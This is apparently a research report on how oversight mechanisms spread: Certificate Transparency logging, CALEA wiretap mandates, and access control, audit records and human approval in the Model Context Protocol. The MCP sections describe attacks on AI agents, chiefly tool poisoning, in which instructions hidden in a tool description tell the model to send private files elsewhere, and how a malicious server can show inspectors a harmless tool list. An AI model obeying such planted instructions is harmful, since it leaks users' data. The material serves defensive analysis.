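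A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose C5 and C6 arrive. The log combines their hashes into H56, and the new root, R6, is the hash of R4 and H56. An auditor who kept R4 asks for H56, combines the two and compares the result with R6. If the log's operator had replaced C2 in the meantime, the left half of the tree would no longer produce R4 and the check would fail. (Most other tree sizes need a few more hashes.)

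A dishonest log could still show one tree to its victims and a different one to everybody else, each internally consistent. People in different places can detect this only by comparing the roots they received.

The proofs also can't show whether a certificate is legitimate. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) explains that an auditor can produce cryptographic evidence of a log's misbehaviour, while a monitor can only find certificates that look suspicious. Usually only the domain's owner knows whether they requested a certificate. An audit log of AI agents' actions would have the same limit, since proof that a record is intact doesn't show that the recorded action was authorised.

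### How browsers made logging compulsory

Chrome introduced the requirement in three stages:

| Start | Certificates that needed timestamps | Penalty in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Extended validation certificates, for which the authority also checks a company's legal identity | The address bar no longer shows the company's name |
| June 2016 | All new certificates from Symantec | Possible warning page |
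| 30 April 2018 | All new certificates from public authorities | Full-page warning, from July 2018 |

The first stage supplied the evidence for the second. In September 2015, Google found in the logs an extended validation certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it during a test. Symantec first admitted to 23 such test certificates, but further investigation found 164 more for other organisations' domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log all the certificates it issued.

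Google planned the third stage for October 2017 but postponed it to give the industry more time. By 2018, about a third of web connections supported CT, according to *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018). Apple began enforcing a similar rule in October 2018, and Firefox followed on desktop in February 2025.

Certificate authorities complied because customers would not buy a certificate that caused a warning in the most popular browser, and could easily switch to a competitor. Compliance was also fairly easy and inexpensive. Submitting certificates to the logs was free, existing certificates did not have to be replaced before they expired, and site owners usually had nothing to do because the timestamps came inside their next certificate. Chrome could be stricter than the mailbox providers had been with DMARC, because a few dozen authorities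 could make nearly every new certificate comply.

### What the logs have caught, and missed

In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found more unauthorised Symantec certificates in the logs. Google and Mozilla investigated, and their browsers stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates during 2018, after Symantec had sold its certificate business. Companies can also use the logs to find certificates that aren't part of an attack. In 2016 Facebook's monitoring found certificates for some of its subdomains that a contractor had obtained without the security team's knowledge.

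These discoveries all came after the authority had issued the certificate. The delay can be short. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) found that Censys, a company that scans the internet, picked up most new certificates soon after the logs published them. But somebody still has to recognise the problem. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the IP address of Cloudflare's public resolver. They were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders pointed them out. Cloudflare runs its own logs and sells monitoring, yet its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses. The harm was limited because Microsoft was the only major platform that trusted Fina.

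A small business is even less likely to notice. Running a monitor means continuously copying entire logs, so most owners who want one rely on a monitoring service, as Dahlberg and Pulls (2017) note in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*. They must trust the service to report everything it finds. Dahlberg and Pulls propose an extension that would let owners verify this.

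Discovering a bad certificate also doesn't by itself stop it from working. In October 2026 a researcher reported that eight signing keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian authority, contained too little randomness. Anyone could use them to forge a certificate for any website, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). To satisfy Chrome, a forger would still have needed timestamps, and getting them would have put the forgery in a public log. But browser makers had to act to stop forgeries from working. Google blocked the keys remotely, without requiring users to update or restart Chrome, and Mozilla removed one of eMudhra's roots, according to Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026). Software that doesn't receive such changes would still accept a forgery.

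### Browser power, privacy and cost

A common objection to this system is that a few browser makers effectively regulate the web. They choose which authorities and logs to trust, and authorities have nowhere to appeal. In December 2026 Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will reject certificates from authorities that use P-256, a common type of cryptographic key. Authorities and site owners have just over three months to replace the affected certificates. Hurst estimates that about 23% of current certificates depend on such keys, though nearly all will expire before the deadline. The rule followed a US government warning about advances in breaking cryptography, but nobody has publicly explained those advances, so outsiders can't judge whether the hurry is justified.

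Google's own authority accounts for 15.2 of those 23 percentage points, so the rule does not simply burden Google's competitors. Hurst, who founded that authority, takes this as a sign that Chrome's makers consider the danger real. Google still made the decision alone, but CT makes such power somewhat easier to check. Because the certificates are in public logs, Hurst could estimate the rule's effect within a day, and anyone can examine the evidence when a browser maker accuses an authority of issuing false certificates.

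Public logs also reveal names that organisations may want to keep private. A certificate for a subdomain named after an unannounced product reveals the product, and attackers can search the logs for new services to probe. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency* tested this with subdomains disclosed only through the logs, and scanners began probing them within minutes. An organisation can avoid some of this exposure by using a wildcard certificate, which covers all its subdomains without naming them, or a private authority for internal systems, since CT applies only to public authorities. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* proposes hiding subdomain names cryptographically, but browsers have not adopted this. Proper access controls make an exposed name less of a risk to the service behind it, but they don't help a company that needs to keep the name itself secret.

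Logs are also expensive to run, and an error in one can be impossible to repair. In 2021 a flipped bit, probably from a hardware fault, corrupted an entry in one of DigiCert's logs. DigiCert had already signed a root that included the error, so it could not repair the log and had to stop accepting new certificates there. Large authorities and technology companies pay for most logs, so others can use them for free, but the system depends on a small group. Logs will have to record more certificates as the industry cuts the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47 by 2029. Operators have responded by splitting logs by expiry date, so that they can close old ones, and by storing the trees as plain files, which are cheaper to serve.

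The next change would build logging into the certificate itself. Chrome plans to support Merkle Tree Certificates from early 2027, mainly because quantum-resistant signatures are much larger than today's. An authority will issue these certificates by adding them to a log, and each will contain a proof that it is in the log. Most other major browser makers have also announced support.

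## Telephone networks: wiretap access required by law

The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994) required US telephone companies to build wiretap access into their networks. Unlike HTTPS and DKIM, which protect the organisations that adopt them or their customers, CALEA gave an outside overseer, a government agency with a court order, access to other people's calls. Carriers had little reason of their own to provide this access, so the law had to compel them. After ten years and more than $450 million of public spending, the FBI estimated that only 10 to 20% of landline switches, the machines that connect calls, had the required software turned on.

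### What digital switching changed

In older telephone networks, police could tap a suspect's calls by connecting to the pair of wires between the suspect's home and the local exchange. Digital networks carry many calls along one line. A forwarded call may never reach the suspect's own wires, and a mobile phone has no wires to tap. Since 1970, US law had required companies to help with authorised wiretaps, but not to install equipment that made wiretaps possible. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA)* explains that Congress passed the act because digital and wireless technology was making authorised surveillance harder.

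Under CALEA, a carrier that receives a lawful order must be able to:

- isolate one subscriber's calls and let the government intercept them, without including anyone else's
- supply call-identifying information, such as the numbers at each end
- deliver both to a government site away from the carrier's premises
- do this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of other communications

Equipment makers must supply the necessary features in reasonable time and at a reasonable price.

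Congress also limited what the government could demand. No agency may dictate the design of a network or block a new service. Carriers don't have to decrypt messages that customers encrypted themselves. A carrier's employee must take part in switching on each tap. "Information services", such as email, are exempt. The 1994 House report, which the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) quotes, describes the aim as balancing a narrow interception capability against privacy and innovation.

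Congress authorised $500 million to modify equipment that carriers had installed by 1 January 1995. If the government didn't pay to modify that equipment, it counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it. Carriers generally had to pay to make newer equipment comply, and had until 25 October 1998 to do so.

### The dispute over the standard

Congress left the technical details to industry. A carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant, and anyone who thinks the standard is inadequate can ask the FCC to set a different one.

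The FBI published its requirements in June 1996. In December 1997 an industry group published an interim standard that left out nine of the capabilities law enforcement wanted, which became known as the punch list. One would have shown police who joined, left or was on hold during a conference call. Another would have captured the digits a suspect pressed after a call connected. Those digits may be the number a calling card user is really calling, but they could also be a bank account PIN.

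In March 1998 the FBI and the Justice Department asked the FCC to add all nine. A day earlier the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, had argued that the same standard already went too far in tracking callers' locations and failed to protect privacy on packet networks. Such networks, including the internet, send addresses and content together, so an agency entitled only to the addresses might receive the content too.

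The deadlines moved repeatedly, as the audit *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2006) records:

| Date | Decision or request | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | The FCC gives all carriers more time because compliant equipment doesn't exist | 30 June 2000 |
| August 1999 | The FCC requires the interim standard and six of the nine punch-list items | 30 September 2001 for the six items |
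| August 2000 | An appeals court sends four of the six back to the FCC for further work | |
| April 2002 | The FCC requires all six again | 30 June 2002 |
| Mid-2002 | 607 carriers seek extensions covering 7,317 switches | 30 June 2004 |
| Mid-2004 | About 400 carriers seek extensions covering 1,287 switches | 30 June 2006 |

The auditors consider the slow, contested standards process the main reason for the delay on landlines. Qwest, a carrier, estimated that the punch list made up only 5% of the capabilities law enforcement required. Its share of the cost was larger. In 1999, manufacturers expected revenue of $916 million from the interim standard and $414 million from the punch list, according to their figures reproduced by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General.

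One carrier thought the FBI should have accepted a basic standard and added to it later, rather than ask for everything at the start. This seems right because manufacturers were reluctant to build equipment for a standard that might change. The FBI complained that industry controlled the process. Its opinion counted as a single vote in one later standards group, and it stopped participating actively in 2003. Civil-liberties advocates thought the FBI had too much influence. CDT (2009) wrote that the FCC's 1999 decision "brushed aside privacy and cost concerns" and largely sided with the FBI.

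### What the money bought

By March 1998, seven months before the original deadline, no carrier had modified any equipment under CALEA and the FBI had paid carriers nothing, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. About $397 million of the eventual $500 million reached the fund only in the 2000 and 2001 fiscal years. The FBI used most of the money to buy software licences in bulk from manufacturers, so carriers could get the software free. But carriers still had to activate it, and many wanted further payment to do so on old switches.

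In 2006 the FBI estimated that the software was active on about 50% of older mobile switches, 90% of newer ones, and 10 to 20% of landline switches. The landline estimate is uncertain. The FBI assumed that carriers had complied if they hadn't asked for more time, carriers didn't have to report their progress, and the FCC didn't know how many carriers there were.

Five landline carriers told the auditors that all 1,285 of their newer switches complied, but only 39% of their 4,135 older ones did. The combined rate was 54%, far above the FBI's national estimate. These five carriers may not be typical, but the difference between old and new equipment makes sense. Carriers could get the capability when they replaced their switches, and they could legally leave old switches as they were until the government paid to upgrade them.

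Activation could be inexpensive. Two carriers agreed to it for a total of $4.5 million, or about $2,500 per switch. Another asked for $170 million, and the FBI broke off talks.

The FBI never took a carrier to court for non-compliance. It explained that old equipment counted as compliant until the government paid, and that carriers had extensions for the rest. An industry representative inferred that no carrier's failure had ever cost the police important evidence. Local police explained instead that they didn't bother to get a court order if they knew a carrier couldn't carry out the tap. One agency would have had to wait three months for a hearing.

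Where the software was active, law enforcement found it very useful. Before CALEA, officers and carrier staff had to be present at the switch, and intercepted data could take several weeks to arrive. With CALEA, a carrier could set up taps from a central office, often within a day. The poor landline figures mattered less because 88% of the wiretaps that courts authorised in 2004 involved portable devices. The auditors advised the FBI to reconsider spending its last $45 million on landlines.

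Police were more worried about new services. The FBI gave the auditors 57 case reports, of which 23 described failed intercepts. None of the failures involved a landline, but 16 involved push-to-talk, a walkie-talkie service that some mobile carriers had launched without a way to tap it. A New York official said carriers were "doing what the criminals couldn't do – putting law enforcement out of business".

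On 5 August 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to companies that provide broadband over their own facilities and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. An appeals court upheld the extension in June 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. The FCC again left the technical standards to industry. The extension didn't cover Free World Dialup, whose members communicated directly over the internet. The FCC had ruled in 2004 that it was an exempt information service.

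### Why internet engineers refused

The IETF had faced the same question earlier, when a group working on internet telephony asked whether to include wiretapping features. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list to discuss it, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. In a show of hands, few people strongly supported adding the features, many opposed it, and a sizable number abstained.

The IETF (2000) announced its decision in a memo called RFC 2804. It would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards. The memo takes no position on whether wiretapping is moral, and gives mainly practical reasons:

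- Laws differ between countries, so an international body is the wrong place to implement them.
- Wiretapping features make a protocol more complex, which almost always makes it less secure.
- Somebody has to protect the access point from intruders.
- Existing network tools can already copy unencrypted traffic, and no tapping feature can read messages that users have properly encrypted themselves.

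The memo also argues that a tapping function lowers security even when nobody uses it. A system that can secretly send a conversation to a third party can't guarantee privacy to the people talking.

The IETF's refusal did not keep wiretapping off the internet. Network equipment maker Cisco published its own design for lawful interception, and the IETF's leadership added a note that such designs were vendor-specific and not a subject for IETF standards. Publishing the design was consistent with RFC 2804, which encouraged companies to disclose their mechanisms so that others could look for flaws. Wiretapping was therefore built into the equipment of companies that had to comply with national laws instead of the common protocols, which at least spared networks in other countries from having to carry the same function.

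Bradner (2007), one of the IETF leaders behind the memo, doubted that the broadband companies would meet their new CALEA obligations. He observed that full compliance would be a big change from the telephone companies' record.

### Authentication and oversight access

The motive for a wiretap function is very different from the motive for authentication. A bank and its customers both want the customers to be able to recognise its genuine email. But a person under surveillance would prefer not to be wiretapped, and the carrier bears costs that don't improve its service. One internet telephone company told the auditors that its CALEA solution would cost about $100,000 to develop, plus at least $14,000 a month and $2,000 for each intercept. Its programmers could have spent the time on features for customers.

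Partial deployment is also a bigger problem for wiretaps than for route authentication. An address holder who publishes a ROA gets some protection even if many others don't, and authentication tends to become more useful to its users as more networks adopt it. But if only some telephone services allow wiretaps, a careful criminal can choose one that doesn't, and wider wiretap access gives the people it targets more reason to switch. In an FBI survey of 120 officers in 2003 and 2004, 64% said that criminals were able to evade electronic surveillance, though the survey was small and didn't establish how often this happened.

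Not all oversight has this problem. Part of RFC 2804's definition of wiretapping is that neither the sender nor the recipient knows about the third party. A company that records its own AI agents' tool calls knows about the record and may want it to find faults or settle disputes. Its motive is closer to that of a bank adopting DKIM. An outside inspector who wanted the same record would probably need either a law requiring the company to provide it or the kind of leverage that browser makers had over certificate authorities.

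### When intruders use the access

The IETF's warning about intruders proved correct in Greece. In 2004 and 2005, intruders in Vodafone Greece's network used the lawful-intercept functions in its switches to tap about a hundred mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone wasn't using these functions for lawful wiretaps at the time, so the case also supports the IETF's claim that an unused function is a risk.

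The evidence from the Salt Typhoon intrusions in the United States is less direct. On 13 November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers stole call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered law-enforcement requests. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the hackers also obtained the systems carriers use for court-ordered surveillance.

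The joint statement doesn't say that the hackers got in through those systems or used them to start new taps. Even so, a foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn whom the United States was watching. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that at least nine American providers were affected.

Federal officials responded partly by advising Americans to use encrypted communications. The advice was sensible, but the FBI had told the auditors in 2006 that commercially available encryption would hinder its wiretaps. Encryption that stops a foreign spy from listening to a call also stops an officer with a court order, unless someone other than the callers holds the key.

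CALEA requires carriers to protect the intercept function by preventing unauthorised interception and keeping secure records of any that occurs, according to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that this duty extended to securing carriers' networks more generally. It reversed the ruling in November by two votes to one, saying that the ruling had misread CALEA and that the rules proposed with it would have been ineffective (FCC, 2025). Three industry groups welcomed the reversal in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), arguing that companies need flexibility to respond to threats.

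Senator Ron Wyden takes the opposite view. CISA had commissioned a report in 2022 that found major structural weaknesses in American telephone networks, then withheld it for four years. Wyden argues that publishing it would have given Congress time to impose mandatory security standards and prevent the intrusions. This is hard to establish, because a former official told Gallagher that the hackers used one weakness from the report, in an old signalling protocol, for early reconnaissance but not to break in.

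In September 2026, two senators introduced a bill under which government and industry would jointly write voluntary security practices for carriers (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Ted Cruz, one of the sponsors, argues that rigid mandates quickly become outdated. The money spent on landline switches under CALEA gives his argument some support, but wiretap access would remain mandatory under the bill.

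## Access control in the Model Context Protocol, 2024 to 2026

No law required the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to have access control. Its maintainers added login rules four months after launch and have tightened them three times since, but the rules still apply only to servers whose operators choose to require a login. In 2026 researchers found that about 40% of the remote servers they could identify on the public internet let anyone use their tools.

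### One login, step by step

The rules use OAuth, the common web standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another service. For example, OAuth lets a scheduling app read someone's Google calendar without their Google password. The app uses an access token, a string of characters sent with each request to show that it has permission.

Consider again the employee who wants an assistant to clear old drafts out of the company's document store. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the assistant's first connection works roughly like this:

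1. The client sends a request without a token. The document store's server refuses it and replies with the address of a small file about itself.
2. The client fetches the file, which names the login service that the server trusts. (The specification's term is "authorization server".) The client then fetches the login service's own details and records its official name, the issuer.
3. The client makes up a random secret and opens the employee's browser at the login service. The link contains a hash of the secret, the address of the document store, the permissions the client wants, and the address of a file describing the client.
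4. The login service fetches the client's file and confirms that it lists the place where the client wants the reply sent. It signs the employee in and asks whether this client may have access.
5. The employee agrees. The login service sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code and the issuer's name.
6. The client compares that name with the one it recorded. If they match, it sends the code and the original secret to the login service and receives an access token for the document store.
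7. The client repeats its request with the token attached. The server confirms that the token is valid and meant for it, then answers.

If the token allows only reading, the server refuses the deletion and names the missing permission, and the client can ask the employee for it. The new request also includes the old permissions so that the client keeps them. This is convenient, but it means an assistant's access tends to grow the longer someone uses it.

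Local servers don't follow this procedure. They take their credentials from the settings of the computer they run on.

### What each version added

| Version | Main change | Attack it answers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No login rules | |
| March 2025 | OAuth logins for remote servers | A stranger calls a server's tools |
| June 2025 | Each token works at one server only | A malicious server reuses a token elsewhere |
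| November 2025 | Clients identify themselves by a web address | An attacker registers under a trusted product's name |
| July 2026 | Clients check the issuer's name | An attacker swaps one login service for another |

The launch specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), left clients and servers to agree on their own login methods. This mattered less for local servers, which were MCP's main use at first.

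When the Model Context Protocol's maintainers adopted OAuth in March 2025, they also required the random secret used in steps 3 and 6. This technique, Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), stops a thief who intercepts the one-time code from exchanging it for a token.

Clients also need an ID that the login service recognises. Developers usually register an app by hand on a company's website, and Parecki (2025) points out that this works well when there is one central service. But an assistant may have to connect to a server its developer has never heard of. The March version therefore recommended dynamic client registration, in which the client sends its details to the login service and automatically gets an ID back.

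That version also let an MCP server issue its own tokens. In June 2025 the maintainers gave this job to a separate login service and tied each token to one server. Clients must now name the server they want a token for, and servers must reject tokens meant for any other. Otherwise, if the employee also connected the assistant to a PDF converter run by a thief, the thief might receive a token that also worked at the document store and use it to read the company's files. The protocol also forbids servers to forward a client's token to another service, which might wrongly treat it as already checked by the server.

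If a login service accepts any dynamic registration, an attacker can register a client under a well-known product's name and have replies sent to the attacker's website. The attacker then sends the employee a link to the genuine login page, and if the employee approves, the code goes to the attacker. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the login and knows the secret.

*Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) proposed the alternative that the maintainers began recommending in November 2025. Under this proposal, a client's ID is the web address of a file that lists where login services may send replies. An attacker can't edit the file on the genuine company's website but can publish a different one elsewhere, so the login service still has to show the employee the domain in the client's ID or keep a list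 of domains it trusts. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) makes such a list optional. Many desktop clients also receive replies at an address on the user's computer, where a malicious program could be listening instead.

The July 2026 version addresses the mix-up attack. Suppose the thief's PDF converter names a login service that the thief also runs. When the client opens it, the thief's service forwards the browser to the company's real login service. The employee sees a genuine page and signs in, and the real service returns a code. The client still treats the thief's service as the source of the code, so it sends the code and the secret there, and the thief can exchange them for a token.

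Checking the issuer's name exposes the switch, but login services don't yet have to include it. If the name is missing, the client goes ahead unless the service it has on record for that login has declared that it always sends one. A thief's service can omit that declaration. This fallback does about as little harm as accepting "not found" routes in RPKI, the routing retrofit, because a login service that includes its name protects its users at every client that checks.

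The final July release also deprecated dynamic registration. The May announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) had covered several smaller authorization changes but not this one.

Authorization has remained optional throughout these changes, although Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory since 2025. The specification makes OAuth the standard method for remote servers that ask for a login, but it doesn't require any server to ask for one. The maintainers have repeatedly made logins safer, but they haven't required servers without logins to add them.

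Implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization, according to the announcement of the July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Software also lags behind the specification. In January 2026, the June 2025 version was still more widely implemented than its successor, according to Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026).

### How many servers ask for a login

Zhou and colleagues found the 7,973 servers through two search engines that index internet-connected machines. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29.00% used a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. A static token or key is a fixed password for a program. It blocks anyone who doesn't have it, but it provides no standard way for different users to sign in and approve what a client may do.

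In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) reported that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. This count includes servers with static keys, which explains some of the difference from Zhou and colleagues' result. Their comparable figure is 69.55%.

Most of the rest probably comes from how Padilla chose the servers. The tests left out servers that answered with an authentication error, which is what a properly protected server does in step 1 of the login. The 91.8% therefore describes only servers that could be tested without logging in, and is little evidence of how common OAuth is overall.

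Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, took a smaller sample from two public directories and found far fewer open servers:

| Count | Servers | Open without any credential | Without OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 40.55% | 69.55% |
| Padilla, scan of 21 July 2026 | 464 | 23% | Not reported |
| Padilla, servers tested | 414 | Not reported | 91.8% |
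| Sohail | 76 | 9% | Not reported |

The count by Zhou and colleagues is the best guide to the public internet because it is by far the largest and includes servers that require a login. The studies covered different places, so the lower figures for open servers don't mean that access control improved.

Some servers can reasonably be open to anyone, such as those that give out weather forecasts or public documentation. In a random sample of open servers, Zhou and colleagues found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database that its operators had meant to keep internal. Anyone could query more than 5,000 records containing names, addresses and phone numbers. Padilla also found 687 tools that need no credential and, judging by their names and descriptions, run commands on the server's computer.

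Having OAuth doesn't guarantee that it works properly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one:

- 114 accepted registrations with any reply address, which makes the fake-client attack possible.
- 81 let clients skip PKCE or use a weak form of it.
- 72 didn't show users where the login service would send its reply.

The 119 servers are not typical of all OAuth servers. The researchers could automate their tests only on servers that offered dynamic registration, 46% of the OAuth servers. They then removed duplicates and 573 servers they couldn't test. Of those 573, 316 were behind strict company controls and may well be better protected. The fake-client attack requires the victim to follow a link and approve the request.

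Still, many developers probably introduced the most common flaw by following the maintainers' own advice and adding no restrictions. The March and June 2025 versions of the protocol both recommended dynamic registration and left login services to set their own registration policies. The retrofit needed a repair within a year, and the repair now has to reach the servers that adopted the original.

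### Safe by default on one platform

Sohail's sample suggests why some servers are protected and others are not. It included 150 addresses from Smithery, a company that lists MCP servers and also hosts them, with equal numbers from the most popular, middling and obscure listings. The other 29 were all the remote servers in the official MCP registry. Seventy-six addresses responded:

| Result | Hosted by Smithery | Hosted elsewhere |
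|---|---|---|
| Required a login | 53 | 10 |
| Open | 0 | 7 |
| Connection failed | 3 | 3 |

All the Smithery servers are behind the company's gateway, which requires an OAuth token to start a session, so developers there get a protected server without doing anything. Padilla argues that the easiest way to set up an MCP server elsewhere leaves it open, because the designers had local servers in mind and added network access later. Elasticsearch and Redis, two widely used data stores, also once accepted network connections without a password by default, and their operators later had to secure large numbers of exposed systems.

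Smithery's gateway causes its servers to require a login, but the comparison doesn't show how many of them would be open without it. Developers who choose Smithery may have added a login anyway, as Sohail acknowledges. The 53 protected servers also reflect one company's decision rather than 53 separate ones, and the comparison group has only 20 servers, some of which may be open on purpose. Following the same developers as they moved on or off the platform would be a better test.

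The date of the measurements is also uncertain. Sohail gives it as June 2025 but cites a 2026 version of the scanning software.

### What logins hide from outside scanners

Access control limits who can use a server, but it doesn't protect those users from a dangerous server and can make one harder to spot. In tool poisoning, a server's operator hides instructions in a tool's description, such as an order to send private files elsewhere, and the model may obey them when it reads the list of tools. A scanner can look for such instructions, but only if the server's access controls allow it to read the list.

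In Sohail's sample, 63 of the 76 servers required a login. The scanner could examine only the seven open ones and found nothing wrong with them. Sohail had hoped to train a program to use public information to predict which servers were dangerous, but the scan produced no examples of dangerous servers to train it on.

A scanning company could get around this obstacle by creating accounts on the servers it wants to inspect, but doing this for thousands of servers would be slow, and a malicious operator could show a known inspector a harmless list of tools. Sohail suggests a public log of tool descriptions modelled on Certificate Transparency, the logging system for web certificates. Clients could compare the tools they receive with the logged version, so a server couldn't show different descriptions to different people without being detectable. Somebody would still have to read the log and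 recognise malicious instructions.

The sample was also heavily concentrated on one network, with Cloudflare carrying 65 of the 76 servers. Its Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, was 0.736, and anything above 0.25 counts as highly concentrated under American antitrust guidelines. The sampling exaggerates this figure because Smithery supplied 56 of the servers, but at least nine of the other 20 were on Cloudflare too. Cloudflare often relays traffic for servers that run elsewhere, so it doesn't necessarily host them all, but a failure there could still cut off many agents' tools at once.

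### How the maintainers change the rules

Smithery can set rules only for its own platform. Changes to MCP itself begin as Specification Enhancement Proposals. The core maintainers decide on these, but the lead maintainers can veto their decisions. The July 2026 version was the first released under the Agentic AI Foundation, according to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*. That version removed sessions, so gateways that used session IDs to direct traffic needed rewriting.

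Before that release, the maintainers had no fixed procedure for retiring features. They added request batching in March 2025 and removed it three months later without a deprecation period. The new Model Context Protocol lifecycle policy lets them shorten the usual twelve-month wait before removing a feature to 90 days if it poses an active security risk, but only if there is a published advisory or a documented attack and nobody can fix the problem in place.

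Under the final policy, removal isn't automatic after twelve months; the core maintainers decide on it while preparing a release. The release candidate's announcement had indicated that removing a feature would need a second proposal, and dropping that step makes removal somewhat easier.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), dynamic registration can be removed no earlier than the first version released on or after 28 July 2027. Zhou and colleagues obtained public vulnerability records for the flaw, but the 90-day route probably doesn't apply because login services can fix it themselves by restricting reply addresses. Removing the feature from the specification also won't remove it from servers that stay on an older version.

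Much of the work of implementing a change happens in the official software development kits (SDKs). The maintainers rank SDKs in tiers, and top-tier SDKs must mark deprecated features so that developers see a warning. A proposed technical change also can't become final until the shared conformance suite for SDKs includes a matching test, which makes the change easier to enforce.

But the suite tests libraries, not the servers people build with them. The Model Context Protocol blog reports that the official Ruby SDK passes 100% of the tests. A developer could still use that SDK to run a server with no login, because the specification allows it.

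### Enterprise-managed authorization

Enterprise-managed authorization, an optional MCP extension, became stable in mid-2026, according to MLOps Community (2026). It moves the decision about access from the employee to the employer.

The employee signs in through the company's identity provider, which already handles staff logins. When the assistant needs the document store, the identity provider checks the company's policy and gives the client a signed statement. The client exchanges this statement for an access token at the store's login service. The employee doesn't have to approve each server, and an administrator can manage everyone's access in one place.

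Companies have good reason to want this, so the extension could spread without anyone requiring it. But it needs support from the client, the identity provider and the store's login service. It also gives control only to the employer, and provides no information to a customer or regulator affected by what the company's agents do.

### Whether the core is freezing

The extension process makes oversight easier to introduce because developers can test and redesign a mechanism without breaking anyone else's software. But the process doesn't make even successful extensions compulsory, so an oversight extension that companies don't want for themselves could stay optional indefinitely.

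The protocol's core can still become stricter. Earlier versions recommended that servers send the client a question for the user only while handling a request from that client, and since July 2026 this has been a requirement. Requiring a login on every server would be a much bigger change and probably the wrong one, because it would also shut down legitimate public services. A narrower rule for tools that delete data or run commands would make more sense, but someone would have to define those tools and check that servers described them accurately.

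The maintainers would also have trouble judging when they could safely introduce a stricter rule. Chrome's developers could tell from page-load statistics when few enough sites used HTTP for a warning to be tolerable. MCP has no shared usage data, according to its lifecycle policy, so the maintainers have to rely on what SDK developers tell them.

Breaking changes might matter less when the user is an AI model that can work out how to use an altered tool. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about software interfaces, discusses this idea and warns against easy answers in either direction. The idea is more plausible for a renamed tool than for a changed login, because the model reads the tool's name and description, but ordinary code in the client handles the login token and can fail if the token's format changes.

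Changing the SDK defaults may be more practical than changing the core protocol. Padilla recommends that SDKs require OAuth for remote servers unless the developer deliberately turns it off, which would still allow public servers and leave the specification unchanged. New defaults could also spread quickly because servers appear and disappear so often. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. But these included only nine of the 41 that Padilla rated most dangerous, so new defaults may be slowest to reach the servers that most need a login.

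## Audit records, human approval and agent identity in MCP and A2A

A login controls who can use a server. It doesn't keep a record of what an agent did, get a person's consent to a deletion, or establish whom an agent acts for once it passes work to other agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A) have some support for each of these, but most of it is optional:

| | Required | Recommended or allowed | Missing |
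|---|---|---|---|
| Records in MCP | A standard format for trace fields, if a request has any | Clients should log tool use for audit | What a record must contain, who may read it, and protection against changes |
| Human approval in MCP | A client that passes on a server's question must name the server and let the user decline | A person should be able to deny any tool call | Which actions need approval, and proof that a person gave it |
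| Identity in A2A | An Agent Card | A signature on the card | The person behind a request that several agents have passed along |

### The end of MCP's Logging feature

MCP's Logging feature lets a server send the client status messages such as "Connection failed". Under Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), the server may send them only if the client asks for them in its request, and even then it doesn't have to. The client may keep or discard them. The messages must not contain personal identifying information, so a document store could not use them to record which employee's assistant deleted a draft.

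The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecated its Logging feature in July 2026 and could remove it as early as July 2027. They argued in their proposal that developers already have mature logging tools, and that supporting another one burdened every client and server. They recommend that local servers write to their ordinary error output, and that anyone who needs structured records use OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for collecting data about running software. The maintainers also considered making Logging an optional extension, but thought that retrofitting existing software development kits (SDKs) to treat it as one would be "complex and error-prone". According to the official Python SDK's guide, "Nothing in-protocol replaces" Logging.

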